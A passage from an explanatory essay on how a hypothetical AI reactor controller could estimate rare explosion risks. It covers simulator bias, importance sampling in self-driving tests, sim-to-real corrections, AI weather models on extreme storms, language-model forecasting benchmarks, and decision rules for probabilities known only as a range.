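Both simulators put the risk below the 1% action threshold, so a controller that relied on either would wrongly hold back. The error in the number of pump failures is much easier to find, because the plant has one or two such failures a year. Within a few years, operators could see from the maintenance log that pump failures cause more than one emergency in fifteen. The error in the simulated reaction affects how often a failed pump leads to an explosion, and after a quench nobody can observe whether there would have been one.

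How often pumps fail matters only while the controller's readings don't identify the fault. If the only sign is a rising temperature, which either fault could cause, the controller has to weight each fault by how often it occurs.

A simulator can also leave out a kind of emergency. If one emergency in a hundred started with a blocked relief valve, and half of those ended in an explosion, the true explosion rate across all emergencies would be about 2.5%. A simulator that omitted blocked valves would still give 2%, even if it were accurate in every other way.

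### Why simulators are weakest in emergencies

Many new driving simulators are world models, AI models that learn from recordings to predict how a scene will develop. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that the drivers in these recordings resolve most conflicts before they escalate. The recordings therefore contain very few cars that fail to brake in time, and models trained on them fail systematically in dangerous situations. The researchers added videos of real accidents to the training data, then tried the model on a research van in staged pedestrian crossings. Accident videos show how crashes unfold, but developers choose how many to include in the training data, so their share of the data is not evidence of how often crashes happen.

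Simulated crashes can also unfold unrealistically. According to *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026), existing simulations often omit the last-moment braking or swerving of drivers who notice danger, which makes the collisions overly aggressive. A car tested against simulated drivers who don't react may look less safe than it is, and its developers may tune it for crashes that hardly ever happen.

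A simulation's physics may also be wrong. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compares a real car with its simulation in a J-turn, in which a reversing car spins round to face forwards. Both went through the same rotation, so comparing only that would have revealed no error. But the simulated cornering forces reached about 4.9 g, ten times the friction limit and more than any tyre can produce on asphalt, while the real car reached about half the limit. The researchers suspect that the simulated suspension was too stiff.

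### Importance sampling

Even a perfect simulator needs many runs to estimate a small failure probability, because precision depends on the number of failures observed, as in road tests. Getting a standard error of 10% of the estimate takes about 100 failures, which means about four million runs if one run in 40,000 fails.

Importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues used on language models, reduces the number by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur and weighting the results back. For a simulator, p₀(x) is the probability of situation x in normal operation, and the engineers choose other probabilities q(x) that make dangerous situations common. They run N simulations with situations drawn from q, and record f(xᵢ) = 1 if run i fails and 0 if it does not. The estimate is

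(1/N) × Σ [p₀(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × f(xᵢ).

On average, this equals the estimate from plain simulation.

Suppose the reactor's pump fails in one batch in 2,000 and, without the quench, 5% of those failures end in an explosion. If nothing else causes explosions, the true rate is one in 40,000 batches. The engineers simulate 10,000 batches and make the pump fail in half of them, so each explosion gets a weight of (1/2,000)/(1/2) = 1/1,000. About 250 of the 5,000 pump failures end in an explosion. Together they count as 0.25 explosions in 10,000 batches, or one in 40,000, which matches the true rate. The standard error is about 6% of the estimate, and plain simulation would need ten million batches to be as precise.

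Now suppose the engineers wrongly believe that the pump fails in one batch in 20,000. The simulated batches look the same, with about 250 explosions, but each explosion now has a weight of 1/10,000. The estimate is one explosion in 400,000 batches, which is ten times too low. With a million simulated batches instead of 10,000, the standard error falls to 0.6%, but the estimate is still ten times too low. More runs reduce the sampling error but not the bias, so the wrong estimate looks increasingly certain.

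The choice of q can itself introduce an error. If the engineers made the pump fail in every simulated batch, the estimate would omit any explosion that can happen with a working pump. The altered probabilities have to be above zero for every way of failing, including ways the engineers consider unlikely.

### Faster tests for self-driving cars

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues applied the method to a whole driving system, including its cameras. They simulated a two-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California with five other cars, controlled by models that imitated recorded traffic. They counted a run as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a very low limit.

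The study used the cross-entropy method to choose which situations to sample more often. The method runs a few thousand simulations, picks out the most dangerous few per cent, shifts the sampling towards similar conditions, and repeats. The search ended up with simulations in which the test car was boxed in and the cars behind it drove 20% faster.

Importance sampling produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation. Because the simulator also ran faster than real time, O'Kelly and colleagues put the overall gain over road testing at 10 to 300 times the number of processors. For the rarest events in one experiment, the improvement was modest. With 100,000 runs each, both methods estimated about 20 events per million runs, with a standard error of 9 for importance sampling and 14 for plain simulation. Plain simulation would need two and a half times as many runs to match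 importance sampling's precision.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained the cars around the test vehicle to create danger at well-chosen moments. Most moments in traffic are uneventful and contribute little to training, so the researchers used only the safety-critical ones (Michigan Engineering, 2023). Tests ran 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary simulated traffic. The researchers also drove a real car on test tracks among virtual cars that it perceived through augmented reality, so these tests did not depend on simulating the test car's physics.

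Feng and colleagues say their acceleration keeps the estimate unbiased, but this holds relative to their model of normal traffic. O'Kelly and colleagues likewise say their approach is most useful when the assumed distribution of traffic is accurate, but that it can find dangerous situations even when the distribution is wrong. An engineer fixing the pump needs to learn only that its failure can cause an explosion, while a controller deciding on the quench needs the probability of an explosion.

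*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) tries to correct the frequencies. It describes a simulator in which other drivers make human errors, such as running a red light, and adjusts how often each error occurs until the mix of simulated crashes matches real crash statistics. The calculation assumes that crashes caused by an error rise in proportion to the error's frequency. This fails for crashes that need two errors at once, because doubling the rate of both would quadruple those crashes. The method also requires accident statistics, which are plentiful for road traffic but not for the reactor.

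### Correcting a simulator with real runs

Robotics researchers have developed ways to measure the simulation-to-reality gap, the difference between how a system fares in simulation and in the world. The method SureSim, from *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), uses a small number of pairs, each consisting of one task performed both in reality and in simulation. The estimate of the real failure rate is

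(failure rate in many simulations) + (average of real minus simulated outcomes over the pairs).

Suppose a robot arm fails in 10% of 10,000 simulated tasks. In 100 tasks run both in reality and in simulation, it fails 14 times in reality and 9 times in simulation. Adding the difference of 5 percentage points to the original 10% gives an estimate of 15%. This correction removes the simulator's average bias, and nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 paired runs.

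Pairs save the most work when simulated results closely follow real ones. *Sim2Val* (2025) uses driving data to estimate measures such as how close a car comes to other objects at intersections. Together, 138 pairs and 781 further simulations gave an estimate as precise as 807 real drives would have. But closest distance can be measured on every drive, unlike crashes, which happen on hardly any.

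100 paired emergencies at the reactor might well all end harmlessly, both in reality and in simulation, so the correction would be zero. By the rule of three, the real reactor could still explode in up to 3% of emergencies that the simulator shows as harmless. The two candidate figures, 0.8% and 2%, differ by 1.2 percentage points. Reducing the 3% limit to 1.2% would require about 250 real emergencies without the quench, which would take fifty years to accumulate.

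Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, found a way to use simulators without having to trust them. For each possible failure rate μ, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against μ. Before each real trial, a collection of simulators determines the stake λ. The trial's result y, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, then multiplies the gambler's money by

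1 + λ × (y − μ).

If μ is the true rate, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so the method rules out every μ for which the gambler's money reaches 20 units. Only real trials change the money, so a bad simulator leads to poor bets and a wide range of possible rates, but it does not invalidate the range. In Chen and Weng's experiments, the ranges were about half as wide as those from other methods, or about a third narrower with 30 or fewer trials.

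The gain from the simulator disappears when no failures occur. The gambler may not risk going into debt, which limits the stake, so a harmless trial can multiply the money by at most 1/(1 − μ). After n harmless trials the money has grown by a factor of at most 1/(1 − μ)ⁿ, which reaches 20 when (1 − μ)ⁿ falls to 0.05. The rule of three comes from the same equation, so even a perfect simulator would not reduce the number of harmless emergencies, about 300, that the owners need to rule out a 1% chance of explosion.

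Methods that need less real data have to assume more. Chen and Weng describe one by Vincent and colleagues that uses simulated results to bound the real failure rate, assuming a maximum gap between simulation and reality. If the simulator gives the reactor a 0.4% chance of exploding and the owners assume a gap of at most half a percentage point, the bound is 0.9% and the controller holds back. That decision depends on the assumed half point, which nobody has measured in an emergency. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026), which tests simulated robots before they switch to a new way of acting, proves that a larger gap also raises the upper bound on the real data each test needs.

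Chen and Weng's guarantee assumes that the real trials are independent draws from the conditions the system will meet in use. A situation that appears in none of 100 such trials could still make up 3% of those conditions. Staged tests do not satisfy the assumption, because engineers choose what to stage. Staged tests can still show how often a car hits a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van, and traffic records can show how often pedestrians do so. But neither provides evidence about a situation that has never occurred and that nobody has thought to stage.

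### The missing cyclones

The lack of real emergencies would matter less if a learned simulator could predict severe events after training only on milder ones. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this with FourCastNet, an AI weather model. They removed strong tropical cyclones from its training data, then tested it on cyclones stronger than any it had trained on.

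The full training data covered the world's weather from 1979 to 2015. Cyclones have five categories of strength, and stronger storms have lower pressure at their centres. To remove Categories 3 to 5, the researchers deleted every weather map with a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics, which removed a quarter of the data. They trained five versions of the model on each of five data sets and tested all 25 on Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. Twenty of these cyclones had pressures below 970 hPa.

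| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| All | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, strong cyclones kept | About the same |
| Category 3–5 cyclones removed worldwide | Much too weak, with pressure barely falling below 980 hPa |
| Category 3–5 cyclones removed from one ocean basin | Well below 970 hPa for many storms in that basin |

The versions trained without strong tropical cyclones forecast that a storm that was already strong at the start would weaken towards the range in their training data. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, they predicted a moderate Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5, with no sign that anything was wrong. A few forecasts for other storms did reach 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable.

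Standard tests would have missed the failure, because the same versions forecast ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones about as well as the others did.

The training data still included storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these did not help, probably because they get their energy in a different way. Strong cyclones from another ocean did help, since the same physics drives them. In the western Pacific, the versions trained without that basin's strong cyclones did about as well as the fully trained ones on three of 13 storms. Records of severe runaways at another plant with the same chemistry could therefore be more useful to the reactor's owners than any number of records of mild ones at their own plant.

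### What later models can do

In April 2024, a storm flooded Dubai, bringing 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over the area around the city. The training data of three AI weather models contained no more than 33 mm for that area, yet two of the three predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) found that the training data included storms of the same type elsewhere with as much rain or more. Their analysis suggests that the models learned from those storms, and they found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker rain near Dubai.

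FourCastNet gives a single forecast, while newer models produce a range of possible outcomes. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four of these newer models with the European weather centre's physics-based system on weather that broke local records in 2022. The AI models scored better for heat and cold in almost every comparison, but results for wind were mixed. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) also found that AI models scored better for record heat, and confirmed this with weather-station data.

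These results disprove the claim that AI models generally fail beyond local records, but they don't contradict the cyclone experiment. As Van Velthoven and colleagues note, a local record may resemble weather from elsewhere in a model's training data. Their evidence on more extreme heat is also limited. Only 28 cases were more than two local standard deviations beyond the old record, and some of those probably belonged to the same heatwave. For such heat, the AI models did better than the physics-based system mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. The physics-based system predicted such heat about eight times too often, but three of the four AI models did worse than that system on the cases that occurred.

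Cyclone forecasts have improved as well. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts for 41 cyclones from 2025. Google DeepMind's FGN located about 90% of them more accurately than the European system did, but still tended to underestimate peak winds. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) largely overcame that weakness by adding a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones to the training data. This gave their model real examples of strong winds, which ordinary weather maps are too coarse to show. The model predicted the strength of cyclones more accurately than a specialised American system.

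Efficient sampling cannot make up for missing examples. *Conditional Tropical Cyclogenesis Rates via Rare-Event Sampling in a Neural Weather Emulator* (2026) describes steering a learned weather model towards cyclones to estimate how often they form. The model produces too few hurricanes of Category 3 and above, so the researchers had to target a weaker storm.

Another learned model did produce storms beyond its training data. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026), in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, trained StormGen on ten years of rainfall in southeast Texas, leaving out the 96 most extreme storm sequences, including Hurricane Harvey. They then gave it the start of each missing storm and requested an extreme continuation. For a typical storm, about a third of the continuations matched both the real duration and the real peak rainfall to within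 a factor of 1.25. The request specified that the storm would become extreme, whereas FourCastNet had to predict this.

StormGen's storms tend to be too long and too wet. For Harvey, the median continuation put 268 mm of rain on two Houston watersheds in a day, compared with 168 mm in the reference data. Tsao and colleagues say the storms can serve for stress tests but need calibration before anyone uses them to estimate how often such rain falls. A similar generator might show the reactor's owners a combination of faults they had never considered. They would still need plant records to estimate how often the combination occurs, and tests of the chemistry to estimate how often it ends in an explosion.

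## How far can a model's own stated probability be trusted?

When neither records nor simulations can confirm the controller's 2% estimate, its owners can still look at how such estimates tend to go wrong. Some errors follow from arithmetic alone, whatever method the controller uses. Tests of language models' forecasts have revealed others.

### When the analysis itself may be wrong

A calculation gives the probability of harm on the assumption that the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, add the case in which it is not. If X is the harm and A means that the analysis is sound,

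P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and if it does, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The possible flaw alone adds a one in a million chance of catastrophe, which makes the total about a thousand times the report's figure. Refining the calculation until it gave one in a trillion would hardly change that total.

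One in a thousand is a reasonable, perhaps even low, estimate of the chance that a model is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all scrutinized papers as closely as the top journals do. Hospital staff get roughly 1–2% of drug doses wrong. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model ignored how one form of lithium would add to the explosion.

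Physicists once calculated that a particle collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, had less than a 2 in a billion chance per year of producing matter that would destroy the Earth. Their argument had about thirty steps, so an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give it a 0.3% chance of being wrong, which is far higher than the risk they calculated. After the collider had run for five years, two researchers found a flaw. Their corrected estimate was even lower, but nobody could have known that when the collider started. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives a more extreme case, in which a physicist said the chance of a black-hole disaster at a later collider was less than 10⁻⁴⁰, a figure far smaller than the chance of error in any human argument.

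Ord and colleagues accept that a flaw in a model can also make a risk look too high, but point out that almost any other estimate would be higher than one in a billion. The same doubt would lower an estimate close to certainty.

For the reactor, the doubt matters most when the stated probability is low. Suppose the controller states 0.1% and holds back, but there is a 2% chance that it has misread the situation, and half of all misread situations end in an explosion. The total probability is then 1.1%, and the controller should quench. If only 5% of misread situations end in an explosion, the total falls to 0.2% and holding back is right. The decision therefore depends on how often misread situations end in an explosion, P(X | not A), which Ord and colleagues call the hardest term to estimate. If the controller instead states 2%, the chance of a misreading would have to exceed 50% to reverse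 the decision to quench, even if misread situations never ended in an explosion.

One recommendation is to add independent arguments, so that one still holds if another fails. For a chemical reactor, the owners could compare a learned model's forecast with a chemist's calculation of how much heat the reaction releases and how much the cooling system removes.

### Why the forecasts that trigger action tend to be too high

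Even a sound forecasting method makes random errors, so a controller that acts only on forecasts above a threshold will act on many that exceed it only because of these errors.

| Kind of emergency | Number | True chance of explosion | Forecast in nine cases out of ten | Forecast in the tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 6,300 | 0.4% | 0.22% | 2% |
| Severe | 100 | 3.6% | 2% | 18% |

The controller's forecasts are right on average for each kind of emergency. But it states 2% in 630 mild emergencies and 90 severe ones, and the average true chance in those 720 cases is 0.8%. This is the error in the running example, and it arises without any bias towards alarm, because mild emergencies are so much more common that most forecasts of 2% are overestimates for mild ones. Of the controller's 730 quenches, 630 are mistakes.

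The same effect also makes some stated probabilities too low. When the controller's stated probability is 0.22%, the true chance is 0.4%. This error does no harm here because both figures are below the threshold.

The owners could correct the 2% to 0.8% if they knew how common mild emergencies are and how large the errors tend to be. But they would have to estimate both from outcomes, which a quench hides.

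### How often is an alarm right?

A similar calculation applies to a detector that only raises an alarm. Suppose a runaway reaction that would end in an explosion occurs once in 100,000 hours, which is close to the running example, where a true probability of 2% means one explosion in about 88,000 hours. The detector catches 99% of these reactions and raises one false alarm in 10,000 hours.

In a million hours there are ten such reactions. The detector catches 9.9 of them on average and raises 100 false alarms, so an alarm is right about 9% of the time (9.9 out of 109.9). Catching all ten would raise this only to 9.1%, because the 100 false alarms would remain.

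An alarm that is wrong 91% of the time still justifies quenching, because the 9% chance that it is right is well above the 1% threshold. But if the dangerous reaction occurs once in a million hours, the same detector's alarms are right only 0.98% of the time, just under the threshold. Ten years without an explosion would be unsurprising at either rate, so the owners could not tell from their own record whether they should quench when the alarm sounds.

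A second check on each alarm helps a great deal if it fails for different reasons than the first does. If it confirms 99% of real alarms and only one false alarm in twenty, 66% of confirmed alarms are real. If both checks rely on the same faulty thermometer, the second adds nothing.

### How well do language models forecast?

Language models are now about as good as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. ForecastBench, a continuing test, covers economic data, armed conflicts and questions from prediction markets. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that the best model in 2025 had a Brier score of 0.101 (lower is better), against 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. By July 2026, several AI systems had scores statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'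 scores, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The comparison relies on extrapolation, because the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024.

A direct contest in summer 2026 gave a similar result. Ten professional forecasters from the website Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be luck (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

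These systems search for news and often combine several models. A model that answers from memory does worse. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models 3,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without access to news. On the half of the questions that resolved latest, the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, while always stating the overall frequency of "yes" would have scored 0.216. Their paper also cites *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which found that leading models were overconfident on 300 questions from another market, Kalshi, and mostly did worse than stating the overall frequency would have.

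The reactor decision depends on a difference of 1.2 percentage points, and a model's calibration error can be larger than that. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four models forecast 104 football matches. Their confidence in their favoured result was off by 7 to 12 percentage points on average, although much of that could be chance with so few matches.

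Nobody can say how many of the real-world questions concerned very unlikely events. Each question resolves only once, so its true chance remains unknown.

Some of the scores also depend on market prices, which a reactor controller would not have in an emergency. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price for its market questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of 527 forecasters had reliably beaten that price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses in the models, but ForecastBench's own team reported the copying.

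### Rare events in simulated worlds

Researchers can learn the true chance of a rare event in a computer game by replaying the game many times. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) ran 15 cities in Micropolis, a version of the city-building game SimCity, and paused each one twice. At each pause, they gave 24 language models a written report on the city and asked what would happen over the next three to ten game years, including whether disasters would strike. They then replayed the game 1,000 times from each pause and counted how often each event occurred. They did the same with FreeCiv, a strategy game in which civilizations compete.

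The table covers only events that had a true chance of 5% or less and happened in at least one replay. The base rate is the average frequency of the same kind of event in the other cities or games.

| | Micropolis | FreeCiv |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about rare events | 940 | 300 |
| Average true chance | 1.5% | 2% |
| Average forecast, lowest and highest model | 5% and 30% | 13% and 34% |
| Models that beat the base rate | 16 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
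| Correlation between models' rankings on rare and on ordinary events | 0.76 | −0.70 |

Every model overestimated the rare events on average. Part of the overestimate comes from how Lee and colleagues chose the questions. If the report does not reveal which events are rare, a sensible forecaster will give them all a middling probability, and its forecasts for the rare ones will look too high. The replays also started from the full state of the game, while the models saw only a summary, and most of the models had little time to reason. But many models still failed to beat the base rate, which uses no information about the particular city or game.

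In Micropolis, a model that did well on ordinary events usually did well on rare ones too. In FreeCiv the relationship was reversed, because the models that gave low probabilities to everything did best on rare events but worse on ordinary ones. Skill at forecasting ordinary events is therefore not reliable evidence of skill at forecasting rare ones, even within the same game.

The selection effect also appeared in FreeCiv. On events with a true probability between 5% and 95%, the models' forecasts were too low on average. But among forecasts of 90% or more, the stated probability averaged 92% and the true probability averaged 70%. The researchers had spread the true probabilities evenly, so the size of that gap would differ on other questions.

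### Growth that may suddenly stop

A runaway reaction speeds up until something stops it, and language models have trouble forecasting that pattern. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, showed models the start of 50 simulated epidemics, in which infections grew exponentially until a public-health measure ended the growth. More capable models forecast the later numbers less accurately than less capable ones did, but they were more accurate when growth was linear before the trend changed.

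The stronger models identified the exponential trend but extended it too far. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices during the hyperinflation of the 1980s, its explanation correctly mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise them, but its central estimates still followed the trend and were about seven million times too high. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that fluent explanations can hide poor calibration.

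Six months later, the same researchers and a colleague got contrary results. In their new FreeCiv test, more capable models gave better numerical forecasts at every time horizon, and high outcomes were more common than the forecasts implied. Lee and colleagues measured how often outcomes exceeded the level that each model had given a 25% chance of being exceeded. This happened 56% of the time for outcomes 150 turns ahead and 82% of the time for historical measles counts 20 weeks ahead. Merrill and colleagues had used the same measles records to show that stronger models' upper estimates were too high for routine seasons. An owner who wanted to correct a language model's forecast of a runaway reaction would therefore not know whether to raise or lower it.

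### Is a good record on ordinary questions evidence?

A good record shows that a forecaster can weigh evidence and use base rates, skills that emergencies also require. It is much weaker evidence that when the forecaster says 2%, the true chance isn't 0.8%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor illustrate this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* with two imaginary forecasters. One always states the true chance. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so it can overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. They calculate that, if true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it takes around a hundred million forecasts for the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better under a logarithmic score, and around a trillion under the Brier score.

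Those numbers are so large because the two forecasters predict different events, and luck on the ordinary ones outweighs the small difference in skill. If both predict the same events, their scores differ only where the true chance is below 1%. By the same method, roughly 100,000 events are enough, including about 1,000 with a chance below 1%. So the error can be detected, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor conclude, but a reactor with five emergencies a year would take two centuries to produce 1,000 cases.

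Agreement between forecasters is not much of a substitute for checking forecasts against outcomes. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked two AI systems how likely American respiratory infections were to halve by 2040. They answered 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. All three may have relied on the same evidence and made the same mistake. Li and colleagues found that different models' errors had a correlation of 0.62 on the later Polymarket questions. Part of that correlation arises because every forecaster tends to miss surprising outcomes, but the leading models also converged on the same hedged predictions. A second language model therefore does not provide the independent argument that Ord and colleagues recommend.

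Alexander also asked the two systems for the probability of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, a goal of his own movement. They gave 1% and 2.2%. He decided that such systems aren't reliable on this kind of question, but admitted that he had rejected their answers the first time they seriously challenged his views.

### Should anyone act on a number that nobody can check?

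Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. An estimate can rest on a reference class (a set of similar past cases), as in car insurance, or on an accepted theory. Scientists have both for asteroid impacts, since they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and calculate the effects of a large one. Narayanan and Kapoor regard the published numbers for extinction caused by AI as guesses because they have neither basis.

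In a months-long tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, even though participants had tried to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a guess is not enough. They prefer policies that would do some good whether the risk is large or negligible. They object only to using such forecasts in public policy, and accept that the forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers.

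Forecasters reply that people who refuse to state a probability still rely on one. Anyone who calls a risk negligible is judging its probability, but without a number, others cannot compare that judgment with their own or see whether it changes with new evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make a judgment about probabilities when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes the related point that the engineers who warned NASA before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 had no large statistical trials either. When a choice is unavoidable, doing nothing is one of the options, and people have only rough probabilities to guide them.

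The forecasters are right about the controller's position during an emergency. If the threshold for acting is 1%, holding back is a bet that the chance of an explosion is below 1%, whether or not the controller states a number. But Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for a justification applies earlier, when the owners decide whether to connect the controller to the quench. At that point, the workers and neighbours who would bear the consequences can reasonably ask where the 2% estimate comes from.

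The owners could answer this question better than anyone could for extinction, because they have records of milder emergencies and a theory of the chemistry. That evidence might justify a range, such as 0.5% to 3%, better than a single figure of 2%. But the action threshold lies inside that range, so the controller would still need a rule for deciding whether to act.

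## Which decision rules work when the probability is known only as a range?

Economists and statisticians have proposed many rules for choosing an action when the evidence supports only a range of probabilities, such as the reactor's 0.5% to 3%. The choice among these rules matters most when every option could end in disaster.

Suppose the quench may also release a toxic gas. It still prevents an explosion and ruins a reactor worth 50 million, but a gas release would cost 5,000 million, as much as an explosion.

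### Three models of one emergency

The owners' engineers have three models of what is happening in the reactor. In the mild model, the heat comes from an impurity that will probably do little harm by itself but could react with the quench. The moderate and severe models both describe a runaway reaction, at different speeds. The weights are the engineers' judgments of how likely each model is to be right, and the costs are in millions.

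| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Chance of an explosion without the quench | 0.2% | 3% | 10% |
| Chance of a toxic release after the quench | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Expected cost of waiting | 10 | 150 | 500 |
| Expected cost of quenching | 300 | 100 | 100 |

Under the mild model, for example, quenching costs 50 for the reactor plus 5% of 5,000 for the possible release.

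The chance of a release, r, raises the action threshold. Quenching is cheaper when p × L > C + r × L, or p > C/L + r. The threshold is therefore 6% under the mild model and 2% under the other two. Waiting is cheaper only if the mild model is right.

### Averaging the models

Let c(a, m) be the expected cost of action a if model m is right, and w(m) the weight of that model. The standard rule chooses the action with the lowest average cost,

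Σ w(m) × c(a, m).

Waiting costs 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 150 + 0.1 × 500 = 101 million on average, and quenching costs 220 million, so the controller waits. Averaging the probabilities first leads to the same decision. The average chance of an explosion is 2.02%, close to the controller's original 2%, but the average chance of a release is 3.4%, which puts the threshold at 4.4%. The chance of an explosion is below that threshold.

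The owners may not trust the weights, but they can calculate how wrong the weights would have to be to change the decision. If the moderate model keeps its weight of 0.3, quenching becomes cheaper only when the severe model's weight rises from 0.1 to about 0.27.

### Assuming the worst

The worst-case rule uses no weights. It looks at the highest expected cost of each action under any admitted model,

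max over m of c(a, m),

and chooses the action for which this is lowest. Waiting could cost 500 million and quenching 300 million, so the controller quenches.

The modern version comes from *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, working paper 1986, published 1989), which starts from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and urn B holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colours. Offered $100 for correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn from an urn, many people prefer to bet on urn A, whichever colour they have to bet on. No single probability can explain this, because preferring A for black implies that black has a chance below one half in urn B, and preferring A for red implies the same of red, yet the two chances must add up to one.

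The worst-case rule explains it. Someone who thinks many mixtures are possible judges a bet on black by the mixture with the fewest black balls, and a bet on red by the mixture with the fewest red ones.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of conditions behaves as if following the worst-case rule for some set of probabilities. One condition is that hedging never hurts. For urn B, tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on gives an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so the toss should be at least as attractive as either bet. The theorem supports an older criterion from the statistician Abraham Wald, who recommended guarding against the worst case when no prior probabilities are available. Distributionally robust optimization, common in engineering, applies the worst-case rule to a set of probability distributions, often all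 those within a chosen distance of an estimate from data.

### Minimising regret

Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, suggested judging an action by how much worse it could turn out than the best alternative. The regret of an action under a model is its cost minus the lowest cost that any available action has under that model. Minimax regret chooses the action with the smallest value of

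max over m of [c(a, m) − min over b of c(b, m)],

where b runs through all the available actions.

If the mild model is right, quenching costs 290 million more than waiting. If the severe model is right, waiting costs 400 million more than quenching. The greatest possible regret is therefore 290 million for quenching and 400 million for waiting, so the controller quenches.

In this case the regret and worst-case rules favour the same action, but they can favour different ones. If the severe model added a loss of 10,000 million whatever the controller did, the worst cases would be 10,500 million for waiting and 10,100 million for quenching, and the mild model would no longer influence the worst-case rule. The regrets would not change, because the extra loss is the same for both actions. Savage later lost faith in this family of rules. The 1972 edition of his book on the foundations of statistics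 counts minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of the frequentist school (Savage, 1972).

### Smooth ambiguity aversion

Averaging ignores disagreement between the models, and the worst-case rule ignores their weights. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule that takes both into account. (Their paper appeared in a journal in 2005.) It calculates the expected utility u(a, m) of each action under each model, passes it through a function φ, and then averages:

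Σ w(m) × φ(u(a, m)).

For the reactor, utility can simply be minus the cost. If φ is a straight line, the rule is ordinary averaging. If φ is concave, so that it falls ever more steeply as utility gets worse, the models with bad results count for more than their weights. Klibanoff and colleagues show that someone whose aversion stays constant has

φ(x) = −(1/α) × e^(−αx),

where a larger α means a stronger dislike of not knowing which model is right. As α grows without limit, the rule turns into the worst-case rule.

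With this φ, taking action a without knowing which of the three models is right is as bad as a guaranteed cost of (1/α) × ln Σ w(m) × e^(α × c(a, m)). The table gives that cost in millions.

| | α = 0 (averaging) | α = 0.005 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 101 | 182 | 282 |
| Quench | 220 | 242 | 258 |

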